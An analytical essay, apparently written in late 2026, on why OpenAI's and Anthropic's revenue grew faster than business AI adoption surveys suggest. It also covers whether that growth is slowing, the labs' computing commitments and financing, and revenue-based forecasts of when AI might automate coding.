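One large prediction is still unresolved. Ma (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted in a podcast episode posted on 31 October 2025 that the company could reach $100 billion in revenue by 2027. To do so, OpenAI would have to double its run rate in the 13 months to the end of 2027, whereas it used to double in seven months.

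The underestimates in the table share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Most forecasters extrapolated from the same few years of OpenAI's history, when revenue roughly tripled each year, and allowed for some slowing. OpenAI then kept to its trend until the autumn of 2026, so forecasts for OpenAI alone were off by less than a factor of two. The larger errors involve Anthropic, which grew more than twice as much in ten months as it had planned to grow in a year.

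## How can revenue soar while business adoption rises gradually?

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 16% of American employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate more than quadrupled in the first ten months of the year.

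These figures are compatible because the Census Bureau counts a business once, whether it spends $20 a month on AI or $20 million. Most of Anthropic's revenue now appears to come from customers it already had a year ago, who spend about nine times as much as they did then.

### What each survey counts

| Source | Who or what it covers | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau | Weighted sample of American businesses with employees, outside farming, every two weeks | Use of AI in any business function in the past two weeks | about 25% in late 2026 |
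| Gallup | American employees, every quarter | Use of AI at work | 16% daily, 53% at least a few times a year |
| McKinsey | Managers at companies around the world, every year | Any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% in 2026 |
| Ramp | Payments by its own business customers, every month | Paying for an AI product | about 45% in autumn 2025 |

The Census Bureau changed its question on 17 November 2025, so earlier results are not comparable with later ones. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. About 9% of firms said yes to that question in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). About 18% said yes to the new one at the end of the year. Poleg, a writer who charts the data, warns against treating the whole jump as growth in adoption. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20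 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17–20% between December and early May, so the rise to a quarter came mostly after that.

A count of businesses also gives a restaurant with ten staff the same weight as a bank with 100,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that they employed 32% of workers. By August 2026, about one-fifth of the smallest firms and more than one-third of the largest used AI, according to *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*.

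Surveys of individuals give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one in which about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably worked for businesses that told the Census Bureau they did not use AI, because employees can use a chatbot without their managers knowing. But much of this use is light. In Gallup's survey, only three in ten employees who used AI used it every day.

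Ramp's payment data is a closer guide to the labs' revenue because it leaves out free use. The share of businesses paying for AI in Ramp's data was several times the Census figure for the same months, partly because many of Ramp's customers are young technology companies. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers in Ramp's data, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). It passed OpenAI in revenue at about the same time, so winning new customers clearly helped.

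Businesses have become good at predicting how many of them will use AI. TechInformed, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reported that just over 20% expected in late 2025 to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. But forecasts of the labs' revenue over the same period were much too low, because adopters spent more than expected.

### Customers multiplied by spending

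Revenue is the number of customers multiplied by average spending per customer, so new customers add more revenue when average spending is also rising. For example, a hypothetical lab might go from 100 customers spending $1,000 each to 140 customers spending $3,000 each. The number of customers would rise 40% and spending per customer 200%, but revenue would rise 320%, from $100,000 to $420,000. The original customers would account for $200,000 of the increase. The 40 new customers would add the other $120,000, compared with $40,000 if spending per customer had stayed at $1,000.

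The same split gives a rough idea of how revenue grew at OpenAI and Anthropic. The middle column is their combined revenue growth divided by the growth in the share of American businesses using AI.

| | Businesses using AI | Revenue per business (implied) | Combined run rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 4.7 times |
| 2026, to the end of October | 1.4 times | 3.1 times | 4.4 times |

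The 2025 figure for businesses is the 68% growth Allen reported for the year to September, using the survey's old wording. The middle column also reflects everything the Census survey misses, including consumers, foreign customers and businesses whose AI comes from other suppliers. Even so, the number of businesses would have had to grow about three times as fast to explain the revenue growth. Growth of 1.4 times a year is close to what the Bass model gives for an ordinary product.

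### Anthropic's large customers

Anthropic's filing allows a better version of this calculation. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, and together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of about $230 each, roughly the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month.

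*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported that more than 1,900 customers had spent at least $1 million, including about 250 that had spent at least $10 million. The filing's spending thresholds and the five largest customers' share of revenue limit how much each group can have contributed.

| Spending in 12 months | Customers | Revenue from the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
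| $10 million or more | about 250 | $11–23 billion |
| $1 million to $10 million | about 1,650 | $2–14 billion |
| $100,000 to $1 million | about 10,000 | $1–10 billion |
| Under $100,000 | about 40 million | $9 billion |

The 10,000 customers in the third row cannot have spent more than $10 billion in total, so the 1,900 customers in the rows above must have spent at least $16 billion, or 46% of Anthropic's revenue.

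The twelvefold rise in large customers suggests that Anthropic grew by finding new buyers. If large customers also supplied 74% of revenue a year earlier, they spent about $2.1 million each on average then, compared with $2.2 million now. In that case, nearly all the growth came from having more large customers.

That conclusion would be wrong, because a customer becomes "large" when its spending passes $100,000. An existing customer that spent $20,000 last year and $180,000 this year adds one to the count of large customers, and it lowers the group's average because it enters near the bottom. Anthropic had many smaller customers that could grow this way. Anthropic (2025) said in a September funding announcement that it had over 300,000 business customers, about 25 times its current number of large customers.

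The number of customers with annualized spending of at least $1 million also rose too quickly for most of them to be new. According to Futurum Group, it grew from 500 to more than 1,000 between February and early April 2026. Few companies reach that rate of spending within two months of signing with a new supplier.

### Revenue from customers of a year ago

Anthropic's net revenue retention, which counts only revenue from existing customers, was about 900%. In June, PitchBook had estimated 140%, with an upper limit of 170%, which would have been excellent for a software company.

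The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from old customers is nine times its revenue of a year ago, divided by its revenue now. Revenue was $2.74 billion in the 12 months to September 2025 and $35.3 billion in the next 12 months, so the share is about 70%.

Share from old customers, by year = (2.74 × 9) ÷ 35.3 = 70%

If Anthropic compares quarters instead of 12-month periods, the answer is much the same:

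Share from old customers, by quarter = (1.382 × 9) ÷ 16.956 = 73%

Both calculations assume that the measure covers every customer, but companies often exclude individual subscribers. If those subscribers supplied a fifth of the earlier revenue, the share falls to 56–59%. At PitchBook's 140%, the share would have been only 11%, and Anthropic would have needed new customers for nearly all the rest.

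*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the 900% to customers expanding from small starting points. That is partly right, but tiny accounts affect the figure less than large ones because retention is calculated from customers' total spending, not the average of their individual growth rates. If one customer goes from $1,000 to $100,000 and another from $1 million to $2 million, their combined retention is about 210%, even though the first customer's spending rose a hundredfold.

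Timing could have a larger effect. If Anthropic compares 12-month periods, a customer who joined in August 2025 and has spent $10,000 a month since then counts as $20,000 in the first period and $120,000 in the second. Its retention is 600%, though its monthly spending never changed. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, multiplied by four, was twice its revenue for the 12 months ending that September. Retention could therefore have reached about 200% if customers had just kept spending at that quarter's rate. The remaining factor of 4.5 has to come from higher spending.

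Morningstar's analyst attributed that to more agents and longer tasks. A company that tested Claude with one team last year may now run it in a product that thousands of people use. The Census survey would count it as one business using AI in both years.

New customers still supplied about $10.6 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, if the 70% figure is right. That is nearly four times what all of Anthropic's customers spent in the previous 12 months.

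### A few very large buyers

The five largest customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $8.3 billion, but only 21% in the third quarter. If they were the same five throughout, their share in the first half was about 29%. Their third-quarter revenue was then 1.5 times its average in the previous two quarters, while revenue from all other customers was 2.3 times its average. Growth was therefore spread across more of the customer base in the summer than in the spring.

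Anthropic also relies less on its largest customers than it did in 2025, when two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its revenue, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网. No customer reached 10% in the first nine months of 2026. Some investors had guessed that the two 2025 customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but neither Anthropic nor the two companies confirmed it.

If that guess is right, part of what looks like deeper use by old customers is AI spreading to new ones. When Cursor signs up another thousand companies, Anthropic's accounts show one existing customer spending more. There is no public figure for how many of the 11,900 large customers resell Claude in this way, or are technology companies of any kind. But even if the top five are all resellers and old customers, other old customers still supply roughly 45–50% of Anthropic's revenue, so resale by the biggest buyers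 cannot explain most of the increase.

The 5–7% of revenue that came from customers who broke Anthropic's rules may not last either, because Anthropic loses it when it enforces those rules. It amounted to $1.7–2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the company's total revenue in the first half of 2025. It is also poor evidence of demand from ordinary businesses.

### Will the remaining businesses spend as much?

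On an optimistic reading, a small group of early adopters has produced all this revenue and most of the market is still to come. Discussing the filing on an investment podcast, Parekh said of Anthropic's 12,000 large customers, "that's nothing". Anthropic has 1,900 customers paying $1 million, and the podcast's host, Ram Ahluwalia, thought the consulting firm McKinsey probably has more.

On the pessimistic reading, the businesses that have not adopted AI are the ones with the least use for it. Knowledge-intensive industries such as information, professional services and finance lead in adoption by a wide margin, while farming, transport and construction lag, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. A roofing firm may eventually buy a few subscriptions to write quotes and answer emails, but it is unlikely to run agents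 all night.

Wider business adoption of AI can add only a limited amount of revenue. If a quarter of businesses use AI, universal adoption would quadruple the number of businesses using it, and revenue would grow as much only if the new users spent as much as current ones.

| Each newcomer's spending, compared with present users | Revenue if every business adopted AI |
| --- | --- |
| The same | 4 times |
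| One-fifth | 1.6 times |
| One-twentieth | 1.15 times |

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate grew by more than the figure in the top row in the first ten months of 2026. The ceiling is even lower when measured by employees rather than businesses, because the businesses already using AI are larger than average. Adoption has more room to grow in countries where it is lower than in the United States, but for revenue to keep growing at close to its recent pace, businesses that already use AI would have to keep increasing their spending substantially.

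Whether they will depends largely on work other than programming. Lorica doubts that today's demand is a good guide to future demand, because software developers have been unusually keen customers and other work may not expand as coding can. Companies may build more software when it becomes cheaper to write, but an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims, so it may end up buying less work in total.

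The argument is plausible for claims, but it does not apply to all office work. A company that can analyze a market for $50 instead of $5,000 may commission many more analyses, and a law firm that checks only a sample of its contracts may check all of them once it can. Nobody has good evidence yet on which kind of work is more common.

Businesses currently spend little on AI outside coding. If 100 million office workers each used $75 worth a month, the upper limit on today's average for business users without Claude Code, the labs would earn $90 billion a year from them, slightly more than Anthropic's present run rate. If each used $1,500 worth a month, like the heaviest Claude Code users, the labs would earn $1.8 trillion a year. This twentyfold difference in spending per user would affect revenue far more than any difference in adoption shown in the surveys.

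Surveys about results are also inconclusive. Axios reported that Bain, a consulting firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". McKinsey's flat 37% is consistent with that. But a company that spends $75 a month on each of its 1,000 employees pays $900,000 a year. If its revenue is $300 million, that is 0.3% of sales, and even a return of three times the cost would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in its profit. Such surveys will become more informative as spending grows, because a company that spends 5% of its sales on AI will know whether it is getting anything for the money.

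So far, the labs' revenue has soared even though three-quarters of businesses have been slow to adopt AI. Revenue growth would be much more likely to slow if the heavy users reached the limit of what they can usefully delegate.

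## Is the growth slowing, and what would continued growth mean?

Growth has slowed at both labs, but at different times. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half. Anthropic's growth sped up again in October. OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion for two months and ended November about 20% below plan.

Customers moving between the two labs can produce this pattern, so combined revenue is a better guide. The last row of the table is a projection that assumes OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion and Anthropic's sales either stay at October's level or keep growing at their July-to-October pace.

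| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $5 billion | $7.0 billion | |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion | 48% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion | 75% |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 48% |
| Fourth, 2026 (projected) | $20–22 billion | $12.5 billion | $33–34 billion | 21–27% |

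Anthropic's weak third quarter hardly shows in the total, which grew as fast as in the first quarter. The fourth quarter looks like a real slowdown. Growth of 21–27% a quarter would multiply revenue by 2.1–2.6 over a year, which is slower than in 2024 or 2025.

### Why did growth slow?

Disappointing models are the explanation that best fits the timing of the slowdowns. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini relayed, OpenAI's weak autumn was at least partly due to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. Mowshowitz similarly attributed Anthropic's weak summer to people disliking Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, data retention problems with its Fable model, and OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to recover in the fourth quarter, and its October run rate supports that so far.

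A lab can fix a bad model with its next release. But when one lab has a bad model, its customers mostly switch to the other lab, so bad models explain changes in which lab leads better than they explain slower combined growth.

Price cuts and discounts directly caused only a small part of Anthropic's slowdown. Without the roughly $600 million they cost the company, and with the same usage, third-quarter growth would have been 52% instead of 47%, so they account for 5 points of the 97-point fall. A single round of cuts lowers revenue once, and growth then continues from the lower level. Cuts keep slowing growth only if competitors force another round every few months.

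Computing was scarce and expensive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough capacity to meet demand. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half of its total computing bill, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. The shortage hurt profits, but there is less evidence that it held back sales. Anthropic cut its prices, which a company has little reason to do if it cannot serve more customers. Nolan reported that the company expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes online, so this cost should be temporary.

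A more worrying explanation for the labs is that customers are limiting their spending. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that insiders attributed the flat revenue to customers who had not increased their spending. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that business spending on AI was falling, which fits Anthropic's slow August and September.

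But complaints about cost began earlier. When Anthropic first filed to go public, OpenAI's Sam Altman called such complaints "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios. Anthropic's run rate then rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by the end of July. Companies may take a few months to limit spending after they start complaining about cost. If they are cutting waste, the effect on growth will be temporary, because they can only cut it once, but spending will stay flat until models improve if companies have run out of work worth delegating.

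Competition from cheaper models is the explanation for a slowdown that is most likely to last. Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, told Axios that the risk of companies switching to them was "existential" and growing. Cheaper models do not yet bring in much revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms, which make many of the best open-weight models, earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. That figure understates the threat, because a company can run an open-weight model on rented chips and pay the developer nothing. On Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A model that far behind is good enough for many routine tasks.

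Some people also attribute the slowdown to summer holidays, when office workers use fewer tokens. The evidence for this is poor. OpenAI grew by almost half in the same summer, and Anthropic grew faster in the third quarter of 2025 than in the fourth.

Tighter budgets and cheaper models are the only explanations that easily account for a slowdown at both labs at the same time. No dollar figure has been published for the effect of either, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

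### One S-curve or several?

The growth of 2026 has two possible readings, according to You and Bye. In the first, revenue jumped because coding agents became good enough for serious work at the end of 2025 and programmers started using them. Growth then falls back once most programmers have adopted them. OpenAI's revenue followed this pattern once before. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then took the company to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, more than ten times as much, and growth slowed to about threefold in 2024.

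In the second reading, each new capability starts its own S-curve. Coding agents may be levelling off, but agents that can run large projects, or do office work outside coding, would start new ones. Total revenue keeps growing quickly as long as a new curve begins before the old one flattens.

An invented example shows why the two cases are hard to tell apart at first. In the first case, a coding market reaches $50 billion a year in year 0 and later levels off at $100 billion. In the second, a $500 billion market for office work follows the same coding market three years later.

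| Year | Coding only | Growth | Coding and office work | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $50 billion | | $54 billion | |
| 1 | $83 billion | 1.7 times | $103 billion | 1.9 times |
| 2 | $96 billion | 1.2 times | $179 billion | 1.8 times |
| 3 | $99 billion | 1.0 times | $349 billion | 1.9 times |

Growth rates under the different readings are nearly the same in year 1 and clearly different by year 2, so a few slow months in late 2026 would be little evidence of which reading is right. Anthropic's growth also dropped to 48% in the last quarter of 2025, but within weeks it was clear that revenue was not leveling off.

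You and Bye describe how growth would slow in a maturing industry, from tripling each year to doubling and then to 50%, but they do not forecast 2027 under either reading. If the two labs end 2026 with a combined run rate of about $140 billion, the two readings imply very different revenue after that.

| | Growth in 2027 | Combined run rate at the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One curve, flattening quickly | 1.5 times | $210 billion |
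| One curve, flattening gradually | 2 times | $280 billion |
| Further curves, at the rates of 2024 and 2025 | 3–4.7 times | $420–660 billion |

The readings also differ on where new revenue would come from. If growth follows a single curve, a better model in 2027 would mainly shift programmers' spending from one lab to another. If it follows several, a better model would bring in revenue from work where AI is hardly used now, and coding's share of revenue would fall.

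Anthropic's plans are closer to the single curve. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65 billion ahead of expected IPO* relayed a Reuters report that the company projects revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028. Reaching that from about $54 billion in 2026 would require revenue to multiply by 1.9 each year. But the labs' past projections have been unreliable. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic "optimistically" projected combined revenue of $85 billion for 2027, and they will probably bring in $88–90 billion in 2026.

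Even if models stopped improving, revenue would keep growing for a while as more people learned to use the existing ones. You and Bye think that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and capabilities also improve quickly, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities then stopped improving.

### From revenue to computing and back

Revenue matters to a takeoff partly because the labs spend it on computing. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips to train still better models and serve more customers. This cycle sustains itself if each round is larger than the last.

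Anthropic's accounts show that the early part of this loop is strengthening. Relative to revenue, its computing costs fell from ten times in 2023 to 55% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026). In dollars, they rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

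Spending cannot grow that fast for long unless revenue does too. In the third quarter Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing, down from $2.08 in the second, according to Sacra. Suppose computing spending keeps growing fourfold a year while revenue grows 2.4-fold, its pace from July to October:

Revenue per dollar of computing after a year = $1.72 × 2.4 ÷ 4 = $1.03

Almost nothing would be left for salaries and partners' fees. Either revenue growth has to recover, computing growth has to slow, or investors have to cover the difference.

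By November, Anthropic had already committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Some of the contracts require payment even if Anthropic uses less capacity. The last column shows the revenue Anthropic would need to keep computing costs at 58% of revenue, their third-quarter share.

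| Period | Committed spending | Per year | Yearly revenue needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion | $122 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | $202 billion |

If Anthropic kept growing at its July-to-October pace, its revenue would be about $120 billion in the first of these periods, almost exactly what it needs. If sales stayed at October's level, revenue would be $81 billion and computing would take 87% of it. So Anthropic can meet its commitments at its present rate of growth, but if growth stopped, as OpenAI's did, that would strain its finances within a year. Most of its customers can cut their usage with little or no notice. Kahn reported that the company wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

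AI can also speed up its own development without involving customers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI. Such development could continue through a slowdown in sales, but it also requires chips and the money to pay for them.

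### Customers, investors and lenders

Investors paid for more than half of Anthropic's spending in 2025. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* cites a December 2025 projection of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss before interest, tax and depreciation. In 2026, revenue from customers has covered all of Anthropic's spending. OpenAI still depends on investors about as much as Anthropic did in 2025.

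| | From customers | Shortfall | Customers' share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | $4.5 billion | $5.2 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | none | all |
| OpenAI, 2026 (projected) | about $35 billion | $45 billion | 44% |

OpenAI's shortfall is the cash it expects to use up this year, according to a report relayed by Forlini. The shares are approximate because revenue and cash receipts differ. The cost of computing alone would exceed OpenAI's revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion.

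OpenAI has reserves of about $130 billion, according to an unnamed source cited by Forlini, enough to cover almost three years of losses at this rate. But in December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, after lowering the target and the valuation. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its public offering, according to Landymore, more than its computing bill for the next 12 months. If investors become more cautious, OpenAI will have to slow its computing purchases before Anthropic does.

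Lenders also pay for capacity before any customer does. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of it is for Google's AI chips, called TPUs:

1. A company created for the purpose borrows the money and buys the chips.
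2. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips. Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. Some of that difference is because the lenders of the unbacked debt are repaid last. Similar loans of about $15.2 billion pay for five data centres whose rent Google supports. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth.

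That was in August, before growth slowed. These loans let borrowers buy chips now against revenue they expect later, so they speed up the loop while lenders are confident and would slow it if lenders lost confidence. Investment from suppliers also makes demand harder to judge. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing, and Ehsan pointed out that some of what they invest comes back to them as cloud spending.

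Across the industry, customers pay for much less of the construction. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, about five times the revenue of the generative AI market. Chips and buildings last for several years, and companies use some of them for other kinds of AI, so a year's spending need not match a year's generative AI revenue. But most of the money comes from the technology companies' other businesses and from lenders.

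### Tripling every year

You and Bye also worked out where the trend would lead. If revenue triples every year, it grows almost tenfold every two years, and it would equal today's world economy in about six. With a combined run rate of $131 billion and a world economy of $124 trillion:

Years needed = ln(124,000 ÷ 131) ÷ ln(3) = 6.2

They say the calculation was done "very naively" and is not really a reasonable forecast. Revenue is not the same as economic output, because one company's revenue is often another's cost. They add that a new industry earning over $10 trillion a year would already have a dramatic effect on the world, and revenue would pass that mark in four years if it kept tripling.

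If revenue keeps tripling each year, it will match the size of today's economy in about six years, so by then either growth will have slowed well below that rate or AI will have transformed the economy. Matching today's economy would take about ten years if revenue doubled each year, and 17 if it grew 50% a year.

You and Bye proposed counting the years in which revenue triples. The first such year would end in August 2027, when the labs' combined revenue would have to reach about $315 billion. Reaching that from October's level requires growth at an annualized rate of 3.0 times. Their revenue grew at an annualized rate of 2.9 times between mid-August and the end of October, but nearly all of October's increase came from Anthropic.

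### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project relates revenue to what AI models can do, which an extrapolation over time leaves out. It uses this relationship to estimate when AI will automate coding and then AI research.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimated the date of its first milestone, the Automated Coder, from the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue.

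The revenue version has four steps:

1. Measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which stood at 161 and was rising by about 15 points a year.
2. Fit a curve from the index to the leading lab's annualized revenue, which has multiplied by ten for every 15 points.
3. Guess how much the leading lab will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, and read off the capability that goes with that revenue.
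4. Simulate the growth of computing and research to find when models reach that capability.

After this milestone, automated coding speeds up research in the simulation, which also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The simulation includes the time a lab needs to train a new AI model with better methods, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. A later milestone is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

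The guess in the third step matters a lot. The table uses three invented revenue thresholds and starts from Anthropic's $81 billion in October. One column assumes revenue grows sixfold a year, the middle of the project's 5–7 range, and the other assumes it keeps growing at Anthropic's pace from July to October. Both columns hold the growth rate constant, so this is simpler than the real model.

| Revenue when AI automates coding | Date at 6 times a year | Date at 2.4 times a year |
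| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| $1 trillion | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| $3 trillion | November 2028 | December 2030 |

The project found that its three methods gave quite similar dates. The method based on programmers' speed can be checked by hand, using the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project: AI doubles programmers' speed today, the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and the milestone comes at 20 times normal speed. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months, until about May 2028. Another forecaster got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, but lowered it to 60% because it felt too confident. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

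The three methods' agreement is only mildly reassuring, because they share assumptions about computing and the same people chose the inputs for all of them. Those people acknowledge that their choices may have been subconsciously biased. They also note that revenue depends on more than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing a lab reserves for customers.

Another weakness of the fitted curve is that its tenfold annual growth is Anthropic's, and Anthropic started far behind. The largest lab's revenue grew about fourfold a year, from about $2 billion at the end of 2023 (OpenAI) to $81 billion in October 2026 (Anthropic). If the index rose 15 points a year throughout, the largest lab's revenue grew about fourfold for every 15 points, and the milestone would come later than the curve implies for any threshold well above today's revenue.

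Forecasts that leave revenue out can also give later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which used deliberately conservative assumptions about computing and research, gave a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. The revenue-based forecast is still useful because anyone can check it every quarter, and so far Anthropic has grown more slowly than assumed in that forecast.

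### Will slow companies cap what AI labour earns?

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* uses the labs' unusual growth to argue that people who expect AI to disappoint now bear the burden of proof. The sceptics' best reply is that programmers, unlike other office workers, could buy AI without waiting for their employers. If so, revenue should level off once programmers have bought what they need.

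The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They earned roughly $140,000 each, or about $240 billion in total. There are perhaps 30 million professional developers worldwide, and if they earn an average of $40,000, their wages total $1.2 trillion. Wages for all knowledge work total more than $40 trillion, according to Anthropic's prospectus.

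Coding supplied between a third and 70% of the labs' recent growth. If it supplies the same share of their total revenue, the comparison looks like this:

| | Yearly wages | Labs' annualized revenue | Share of wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software development | $1.2 trillion | $45–92 billion | 4–8% |
| All other knowledge work | about $39 trillion | $39–86 billion | 0.1–0.2% |

The second row overstates revenue from other office work because it includes people who use ChatGPT at home. Even so, the labs earn at least 17 times as much per dollar of wages from programming as from other office work. If they earned the same share of wages from all office work as they do from programming, their revenue would be $1.5–3 trillion a year.

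People disagree about how long that would take. Revenue from other office work would reach that level in four to six years if it doubled every year, and in 11 to 17 years if it grew by 30% a year. The slower pace roughly matches the view that ordinary companies need a decade or two to adopt a new technology. Doubling every year would be slow by the labs' recent standards, but most offices have more to set up first than programmers did.

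The sceptics may also be wrong about where the limit comes from, because the labs' revenue as a share of wages can be much smaller than the share of work their AI does. Suppose a lab charges $16 for an agent to do a task that would take a programmer four hours at $100 an hour. The lab earns 4% of the programmer's wages for doing all of the work. Competition could push that share much lower, especially once open-weight models can do the same task. If prices fell by 90% and companies bought no extra work, the labs would earn only $150–300 billion a year even after every office had adopted AI as fully as programmers have now. In that case, AI could do an enormous amount of the world's office work while the labs' revenue barely grew.
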